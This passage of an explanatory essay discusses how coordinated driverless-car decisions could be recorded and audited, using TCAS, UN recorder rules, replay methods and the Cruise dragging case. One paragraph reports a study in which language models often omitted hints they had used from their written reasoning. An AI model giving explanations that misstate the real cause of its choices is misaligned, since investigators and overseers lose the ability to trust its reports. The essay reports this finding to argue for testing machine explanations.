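Several companies make TCAS units, but all follow one published standard, which includes the logic that selects a direction. ICAO has accepted a newer system, ACAS X, as an alternative that is fully interoperable with version 7.1, according to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. Both aircraft at Überlingen carried the same model from the same maker, so there was no dispute between makers over whose program had chosen badly. Cars A and B have no common logic for judging a shoulder.

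A compulsory standard could govern how cars coordinate, but everyone would then depend on whoever wrote it to correct mistakes. After the 2002 Überlingen collision, it took more than 13 years to bring older aircraft in Europe up to version 7.1 of TCAS II, the system that tells pilots how to avoid each other. Carmakers can often update software wirelessly, so the technical work could be faster. They would still have to agree on the change and make sure that cars with the old and new versions could cooperate while it was being installed.

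Driverless cars carry out the plan without a pilot, so nobody on board could repeat the Tupolev crew's decision. But conflicting instructions could still cause a crash. Suppose A and B agree that B will take the shoulder, and a roadside unit then orders B to brake in its lane. If B follows the roadside unit while A relies on the agreement, they may collide even though each has followed a legitimate instruction. All makers therefore need the same rule, set before an emergency, for which instruction prevails.

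Aviation gives TCAS priority over the controller partly because TCAS has fresher information about the other aircraft. That rule may be wrong for cars, because a roadside camera may detect a cyclist whom neither car can see. It could make more sense to let a roadside unit veto a path that it has detected is occupied, but not to let it send a car somewhere that the car's own sensors indicate is dangerous.

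Cars also have far less time than aircraft. TCAS allows a pilot five seconds to react, which is longer than a car travelling at 100 km/h needs to stop. TCAS cannot reverse its advice until nine seconds after first giving it. B could still use its radar to check whether A was braking as agreed, but by the time it detected a problem it might have no safe alternative. Carmakers therefore have to put more effort into rejecting bad plans at the start.

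The greatest difference between aircraft and cars is who bears the danger. Aircraft usually escape into empty air, and the people at risk are mostly on board and benefit from the system. A car may move into a space where somebody is walking or cycling. TCAS has a similar blind spot, because it offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. Regulators can require transponders in busy airspace, but they cannot reasonably expect every cyclist and pedestrian to carry one.

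TCAS does take account of one obstacle that sends no messages, the ground. Each unit receives its aircraft's height from a radar altimeter and does not advise a descent below 1,100 feet. If an aircraft is already descending on TCAS's advice when it reaches that height, the instruction changes to "do not climb", which still keeps it out of the other aircraft's way without directing it towards the ground. This check does not depend on the other aircraft, whose unit may have no information about the terrain below.

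A similar rule would require B to check the shoulder itself. B could agree to stay out of A's path, but its own system would have to reject any escape route that its sensors did not fully cover. In the running example, B would have braked in its lane. Its occupants might have been hurt in a collision with A, but B would not have hit the cyclist.

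## Auditing a coordinated decision

Investigators could reconstruct the last minute at Überlingen partly because the TCAS unit on one aircraft had stored data about the other. An auditor can use two methods to examine what cars A and B did. An event audit reconstructs one decision after an incident. A policy audit tests the decision rule over many situations, before or apart from any incident.

An event audit could establish that A proposed the shoulder, that B's program scored it above braking, and that the cyclist was missing from B's list of objects. It could not show whether N's rule for shoulders was reasonable, because people are sometimes injured even under a good rule and may go unharmed for years under a bad one. A policy audit could show, across thousands of simulated emergencies, that N's cars shift risk from occupants to cyclists. But it could not show whether B moved onto the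 shoulder in this crash because of that rule, a late message or a worn tyre. A court deciding whether a defect in B injured the cyclist would want both audits.

### What investigators need and what recorders keep

An event audit needs the same data from both cars. The table compares that data with what two existing types of recorder store. A crash recorder, or event data recorder, saves a few seconds of driving data around an impact. The automation recorder that UN Regulation 157 requires records when the automated system switched on or off, asked a human to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision.

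| Data | What it could settle | Crash recorder | Automation recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, braking and steering | What each car did | Yes | No |
| System on or off | Whether software was driving | Rarely | Yes |
| Raw sensor data | Whether B could have detected the cyclist | No | No |
| Predictions | Where B's program expected others to go | No | No |
| Plans scored and rejected, with their weights | Why B took the shoulder | No | No |
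| Software version | Which program to test | No | Yes |
| Messages sent and received | What the cars had agreed | No | No |
| Time of day | What happened first | No | To within one second |

Raw sensor data matters because a list of detected objects leaves out whatever the program missed. Without a record of the rejected plans, nobody can tell whether B's program ever evaluated braking in its lane.

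A crash recorder might also have saved nothing. UN Regulation 160 requires it to save its data when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or a pedestrian-protection device such as a pop-up bonnet activates. Car A touched nobody, so nothing would have triggered its recorder. A car that hits a cyclist loses only about 6 per cent of its speed, so car B would have had to hit her at about 140 km/h to lose 8 km/h.

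Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 system. Separate European Commission rules cover the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. An automation recorder mainly serves to show who was driving. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from a British transport research company, explains that the record can confirm that the system was in control. In Great Britain, that would point to the company behind the system rather than the person in the driving seat. Nobody disputes that the systems were in control of A and B.

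A newer UN regulation would require more, but it is not yet in force. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted it as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. They have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth do.

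Vehicles under the new regulation must carry a data storage system that makes safety-relevant data available for oversight, UN News (2026) reports. TRL says that a triggering event also starts a more detailed recording over time, which regulators can compare with how the system should have behaved. The working group on recorders agreed to require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes UN documents on vehicle rules. Images could show whether the cyclist was visible to B's cameras, but not why B's program ranked the shoulder above its other options.

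In February 2026, the working group postponed a decision on what crash recorders in automated vehicles must store, because the requirements overlap with those for the automation recorder (GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026)). It planned the next two stages of its work for March 2027 and November 2028, according to a May status report on GlobalAutoRegs. A proposal from August shows that governments and industry still disagreed about how often recorders should take a reading. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European suppliers' association, warns that requiring non-essential data would raise storage costs.

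### How closely the clocks must agree

The dispute over frequency can determine whether an event audit reaches any conclusion. Sidorenko and colleagues' example of three cars braking in a line shows why. Car 2 begins to brake 0.5 seconds after car 1, and car 3 is supposed to begin after 0.8 seconds. Suppose car 2 brakes at 4.9 m/s², in the middle of its safe range, and car 3 hits it from behind.

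Car 3 starts 10 metres behind car 2. Car 2 travels 9 metres before it brakes and then needs 18²/(2 × 4.9) = 33.06 metres to stop. The distance available to car 3 is therefore:

$$10 + 9 + 33.06 = 52.06\ \text{m}$$

Car 3 needs 33.33 metres for braking itself, which leaves 18.73 metres to cover at 20 m/s before its brakes act:

$$\tau_3 \le \frac{52.06 - 33.33}{20} \approx 0.936\ \text{s}$$

If car 3 starts braking later than that, it hits car 2. The margin over the plan is 0.136 seconds.

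Car 3's maker might reply that car 3 was on time and car 2 was early. Even starting at 0.8 seconds as planned, car 3 would have hit car 2 if car 2 had begun braking before about 0.35 seconds or had braked harder than 5.34 m/s². The dents alone might not distinguish these explanations, so investigators would have to compare times from different cars' logs.

Let *E* be the largest possible disagreement between car 3's clock and car 1's clock, which supplies the starting time in the warning. If car 3 kept to the plan, its log shows a delay between 0.8 − *E* and 0.8 + *E*. If car 3 was late enough to cause the collision, its log shows more than 0.936 − *E*. Investigators can always tell the two cases apart only if these ranges do not overlap:

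$$0.8 + E < 0.936 - E \quad\Rightarrow\quad E < 0.068\ \text{s}$$

The two clocks must therefore agree to within 68 milliseconds. Since one may run fast and the other slow, each should be within 34 milliseconds of the true time. An automation recorder accurate only to one second is far too coarse.

This assumes that car 3 records the exact moment it starts to brake. If it takes a reading ten times a second, braking may have begun up to 0.1 seconds before the first reading that shows it. A car that kept to the plan could then have a logged delay of up to 0.9 + *E*, and the clocks would have to agree to within 18 milliseconds. With two readings a second, which has been usual for American crash recorders, the logged delay could reach 1.3 seconds even if car 3 was on time, and no clock is accurate enough to make up for that. An NHTSA rule issued in December 2024 raised the frequency to ten readings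 a second and gave makers until September 2027 to comply.

Satellite signals can keep clocks accurate to much less than a millisecond, so the requirement is technically easy to meet. But the recorder must store both the time and an estimate of its error, because the signal fails in places like tunnels. When two cars collide, both also register the impact, which gives investigators a shared time mark to count backwards from. That would help with cars 2 and 3 but not with A and B, which never touched.

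Even with perfect clocks, investigators could tell only that car 3 was late. To find out why, they would also need the messages, since the warning might have reached car 3 late or its program might have waited too long to act on it.

### Replaying the decision with one change

Once investigators know what happened, they can ask what would have happened otherwise. They load the logs into a simulator, together with the software versions that were driving, and run the scene unchanged. If the simulated B does not take the shoulder as the real one did, the replay is not yet good enough to support any conclusion. If it does, they change one thing and run it again:

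| Change in the replay | If B still hits the cyclist |
|---|---|
| A sends no proposal | A's proposal made no difference |
| A proposes that both cars brake in their lanes | B's program chooses the shoulder anyway |
| B's program receives the cyclist's position | The weights or the alternatives explain the choice better than the missed detection |
| B checks the shoulder before accepting | The check does not work for this shoulder |

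The causal shares of Mu and Najib would need such runs too, because they compare what the cars did with actions that nobody took.

Wu and colleagues use this kind of comparison in their tests of V2X failures. They run the same scene twice, once with degraded messages and once with true information about the traffic. They count a crash as a communication failure only if the car relying on the messages fails and the car with true information stays safe. Then they remove faults one by one until they have the smallest set that still produces the failure. In a lawsuit, this would stop N from blaming a late message for an injury that would have happened even if the message had arrived on time.

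Their cars exist only in the simulator, where the true state of the traffic is always available, unlike after a real crash. Neither car detected the cyclist, so investigators would have to infer her position from other evidence, such as the point of impact and the damage to her bicycle. They would also have to assume how she would have moved if B had braked. Careful investigators would replay the crash from many starting positions and report how often the result changed. A finding such as "B hits her in 940 of 1,000 runs" would show the uncertainty that a single video leaves out.

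A more awkward weakness is that N would normally supply the model. N wrote B's software and probably owns the best simulator for it, but N would also be the defendant, and it could run the replay on a version it had quietly corrected. One safeguard is for makers to lodge a digital fingerprint of every release with a regulator before cars use it. This is a short code calculated from the program, and it changes if anyone alters even one line. The fingerprint would prove which version N was testing without revealing how that version works.

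Companies M and N, which make cars A and B, each hold only part of the evidence. Suppose N has B's program and a recording of A's messages. N can replay what happened, but it can't test what would have happened if B had refused to move onto the shoulder, because the recording doesn't contain A's response to that refusal. That test requires running both programs together, and competitors are unlikely to exchange them. An independent laboratory could run both without showing either company the other's program.

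Some learned planners can explain a choice in words, such as "moving right to avoid the braking vehicle", but a plausible explanation may not be the actual cause of the choice. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested language models for this by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Those models answered questions and did not drive, and newer ones may do better, but the result is reason enough to test a car's explanation. If B's program gives the braking vehicle as its reason, investigators can remove that vehicle from the replay, and if B still takes the shoulder, the reason was something else.

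### Testing the rule over many situations

A policy audit starts from the rule that the makers say their cars follow. The auditor draws a large sample of scenarios, runs the programs through them and adds up the risk for each group of people. Suppose that an auditor runs 10,000 emergencies twice, once with the radios off and once with coordination, and gets these invented results:

| Expected serious injuries | Radios off | With coordination |
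|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 60 | 25 |
| Cyclists | 8 | 14 |
| Pedestrians | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 80 | 52 |

If M and N have declared that their cars minimise total harm, the figures support that claim, because total harm falls by 35 per cent. But the figures contradict any claim that coordination leaves nobody outside the cars worse off, because expected injuries to cyclists rise by 75 per cent. An event audit of a single injury would be unlikely to reveal the increase, since each injury might look like bad luck.

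The auditor can also work backwards from single choices to the weights behind them. Suppose a program picks a plan that lowers an occupant's risk by 0.01 and raises a cyclist's by 0.04, and both would suffer the same harm. A program that minimises weighted risk would do this only if:

$$W_{\text{occupant}} \times 0.01 > W_{\text{cyclist}} \times 0.04$$

The program must therefore be giving the occupant more than four times the weight of the cyclist. A single such choice may result from a prediction error, because the program may have estimated the risks differently from the auditor. If the same ratio keeps appearing, a maker that has declared equal weights needs to explain the discrepancy. Auditors can also use this method on learned planners, which have no written weights to read.

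The result depends heavily on the sample of scenarios. If one shoulder in ten has a cyclist on it, the same program will look much worse than if one in a thousand does. The auditor has to match the scenarios to real traffic, or at least publish the assumption. Makers should not see the scenarios in advance, because they could tailor the program to the test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it.

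Detecting rare failures takes many test runs. If 3,000 tests produce no case in which neither car checks the shoulder, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. But the danger between M and N arose only when an M car proposed and an N car accepted, so each combination of proposer and accepter needs its own tests. If ten makers each have three software versions on the road, there are 30 programs and 900 combinations. Testing each combination 3,000 times takes 2.7 million runs. Computers can manage this, but whoever runs the tests needs access to all 30 programs.

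The new UN regulation contains parts of a policy audit. According to UN News, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their virtual testing tools are credible and monitor how their vehicles perform after release. These duties apply to each manufacturer, but the failure between M and N is not a fault in either product alone. Bonnefon and colleagues recommended public investment in tools for auditing driving algorithms, including field experiments, and wanted data on crashes and near-crashes to be open to everyone. Data on near-crashes would be especially useful here because they are more common than injuries and can reveal the same fault earlier.

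### What a car should be able to tell afterwards

Neither audit can establish much if the cars record too little or fail to detect that anything has happened. The Autonomous Driving Alliance and the Technical University of Munich devised a scenario to illustrate this. *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls it the Molly problem. A young girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when an unoccupied driverless car hits her, and nobody sees it. What should happen next, and what information should the car be able to give investigators?

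The scenario deliberately leaves out how the collision happened. ITU says the developer would need to show whether and when the car observed Molly, whether and when it classified her as a pedestrian, and how and how accurately it predicted her movement. The developer should also explain which other hazards the car was tracking. With that evidence, the developer might be able to show that the collision was the best outcome available.

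Sebastian Krügel, Matthias Uhl and Bryn Balcombe surveyed the public about what a car should do after a collision. The great majority expected driverless cars to stop, call the police and record the scene, and thought they should. Respondents judged accidents more harshly if the car could not do these things, even when it made no difference to the victim. They were less willing to pay for the equipment than to say they wanted it. ITU takes this as a sign that the market may not provide it without regulation.

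ITU concludes from the survey that if a car might fail to notice some collisions, its program should penalise manoeuvres that make such failures more likely. This also counts against B's choice, because a car is least likely to notice that it has hit somebody in a place it cannot fully see.

Molly's story does not cover a car like Car A, which helped to cause the injury without touching anyone and could have driven on and recorded over its data within minutes. A simple remedy would be for both cars to save their logs whenever they agree on an evasive manoeuvre. Such manoeuvres should be rare, so the logs would take up little storage.

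In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka had argued more broadly that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which continuously stores sensor data and the system's internal state. "Ethical" refers to the box's purpose, which is to let people establish afterwards how and why a machine caused harm. The box would not judge whether the machine's decision was right. Flight recorders are useful because independent investigators read them and publish what they learn, so an ethical black box would also need an investigating body. The boxes in A and B would also have to store the messages between the cars, in a format that let an outsider match the two records.

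The engineering association IEEE has tried to make transparency measurable with its standard 7001, which defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Buyers and regulators can use the levels to specify what a system must offer, and assessors can use them to grade an existing one. The standard does not prescribe a level for robotaxis. Separate levels make sense here because a car could meet one group's needs but not another's. The cyclist needs an explanation in ordinary language, while an investigator needs the rejected plans and their scores.

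### The Cruise case

Good recordings are of little use if the company that holds them keeps quiet, as shown by the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit the woman, threw her into the robotaxi's path, and fled. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her. It then misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled over, as its rule for side collisions required. It dragged her at up to 7 or 8 miles per hour and stopped on top of her. She survived with severe injuries.

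The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, published its findings in January 2024 with a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent. The woman's legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras the whole time, but the software did not classify or track them. The raw images showed this plainly, but an investigator could not have discovered it from the list of tracked objects alone.

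By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Staff met city, state and federal officials that day and planned to let the video "speak for itself". They tried to play the full recording, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Journalists saw a version that ended before the car moved again. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

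California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of it from another agency and asked for the full video. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned that month, and in December the company dismissed nine senior managers and cut about a quarter of its staff.

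The financial penalties came later:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and closer supervision |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 for a false report, with prosecution deferred for three years |

Cruise's fines add up to just over $2.1 million. Press reports put its settlement with the injured woman at between $8 million and $12 million. Losing its permits hurt the company far more than the fines. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it gave cost and competition as its reasons.

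Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators in the meetings. That makes the case more worrying for other companies, because a firm can conceal something without planning to if everyone relies on somebody else, or on a video, to disclose it.

Cruise was the only company with the recording, but in a coordinated manoeuvre two companies hold matching records of the exchange. If N left A's proposal out of its report, M's log would show the omission. This protects the cyclist only if somebody obtains both logs and M and N do not both prefer to stay silent.

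### Who can demand the records

American companies that NHTSA has named in a standing order must report crashes involving automated driving. According to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a report is due within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, the automated car needs towing, or the crash involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Less serious crashes, mostly those causing more than $1,000 in damage, go into monthly reports.

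The order counts a car as involved in a crash if it contributes, or allegedly contributes, to another vehicle's impact by "steering, braking, acceleration, or other operational performance". Car A's braking was part of the plan that sent B onto the shoulder, so M would probably have to report the crash. Two companies don't normally both have to report the same crash, but they do if they have different information, and only M has A's full log. However, M's duty begins when it receives notice of the crash, and A may have driven away without any sign that B had hit someone.

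These reports contain too little detail to replace either audit. NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism that identifies crashes worth following up. In May 2026 it sought approval to continue the order for three years and declined to add near-misses, because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It is unclear whether the United States will adopt the UN's approach. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked in January for comments on a parallel text, and each country decides how much of it to put into national law.

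Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors who can enter premises and demand documents and answers. They investigate why an incident happened and how to reduce the risk, but the Act says their role is not to establish blame or liability. The German investigators at Überlingen worked under a similar restriction. Engineers may speak more openly to someone who is not preparing a case against them. An inspector could also ask both M and N for their records, which makes this the most promising arrangement for auditing a joint decision. The cyclist would still have to prove her claim separately.

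A claimant needs her own access to the evidence. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs hired an expert to recover crash data from the car's computer after Tesla said it could not find them. Under the new EU product liability directive, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can require it in a form she can understand. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can still try to disprove this.

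The duty falls on the defendant, so if she sued only N, she would have to rely on national procedure to get A's log from M. She would do better to sue both N and M, but she would first have to know that A was involved, and the logs might be the only evidence of that.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Cameras that can show whether a cyclist was on the shoulder also film everyone else nearby. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that driverless cars collect data about several people, some of whom never consented, and that these people can have competing claims to the same recording. The cyclist may want the images as evidence, while a passer-by may want them deleted. B's owner may not want an insurer to learn where the car had been.

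These are good reasons to limit what cars keep, and an event audit needs very little data. The 14 seconds of images that the UN group agreed on reveal much less about people's lives than a day of continuous filming. A car can store its recent data temporarily, overwrite it constantly and save it only after a collision or an agreed manoeuvre. Encryption can restrict access to an inspector or a court. A policy audit can use simulated people, so it need not identify anyone.

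Storing logs only briefly creates a risk of tampering, because a company that has something to lose may hold the only remaining copy. The cars could reduce this risk by exchanging fingerprints of their logs straight after the manoeuvre. If N later altered B's log, the log would no longer match the fingerprint that A had stored. Exchanging fingerprints would reveal nothing private, but it could not show that B's original log was complete.

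Manufacturers object that rejected plans and weights reveal how their software works. ITU expects some of them to resist sharing even crash data for commercial reasons. The concern is legitimate, because a competitor could learn a good deal from a full log. The EU directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and lets courts protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see a document. An independent laboratory could likewise test M's and N's programs together and publish only how the risk fell on each group, keeping the network's parameters secret. Secrecy about the result is much harder to justify, because a cyclist has an interest in knowing how much danger two companies' cars will expose her to, and she has no contract with either company.
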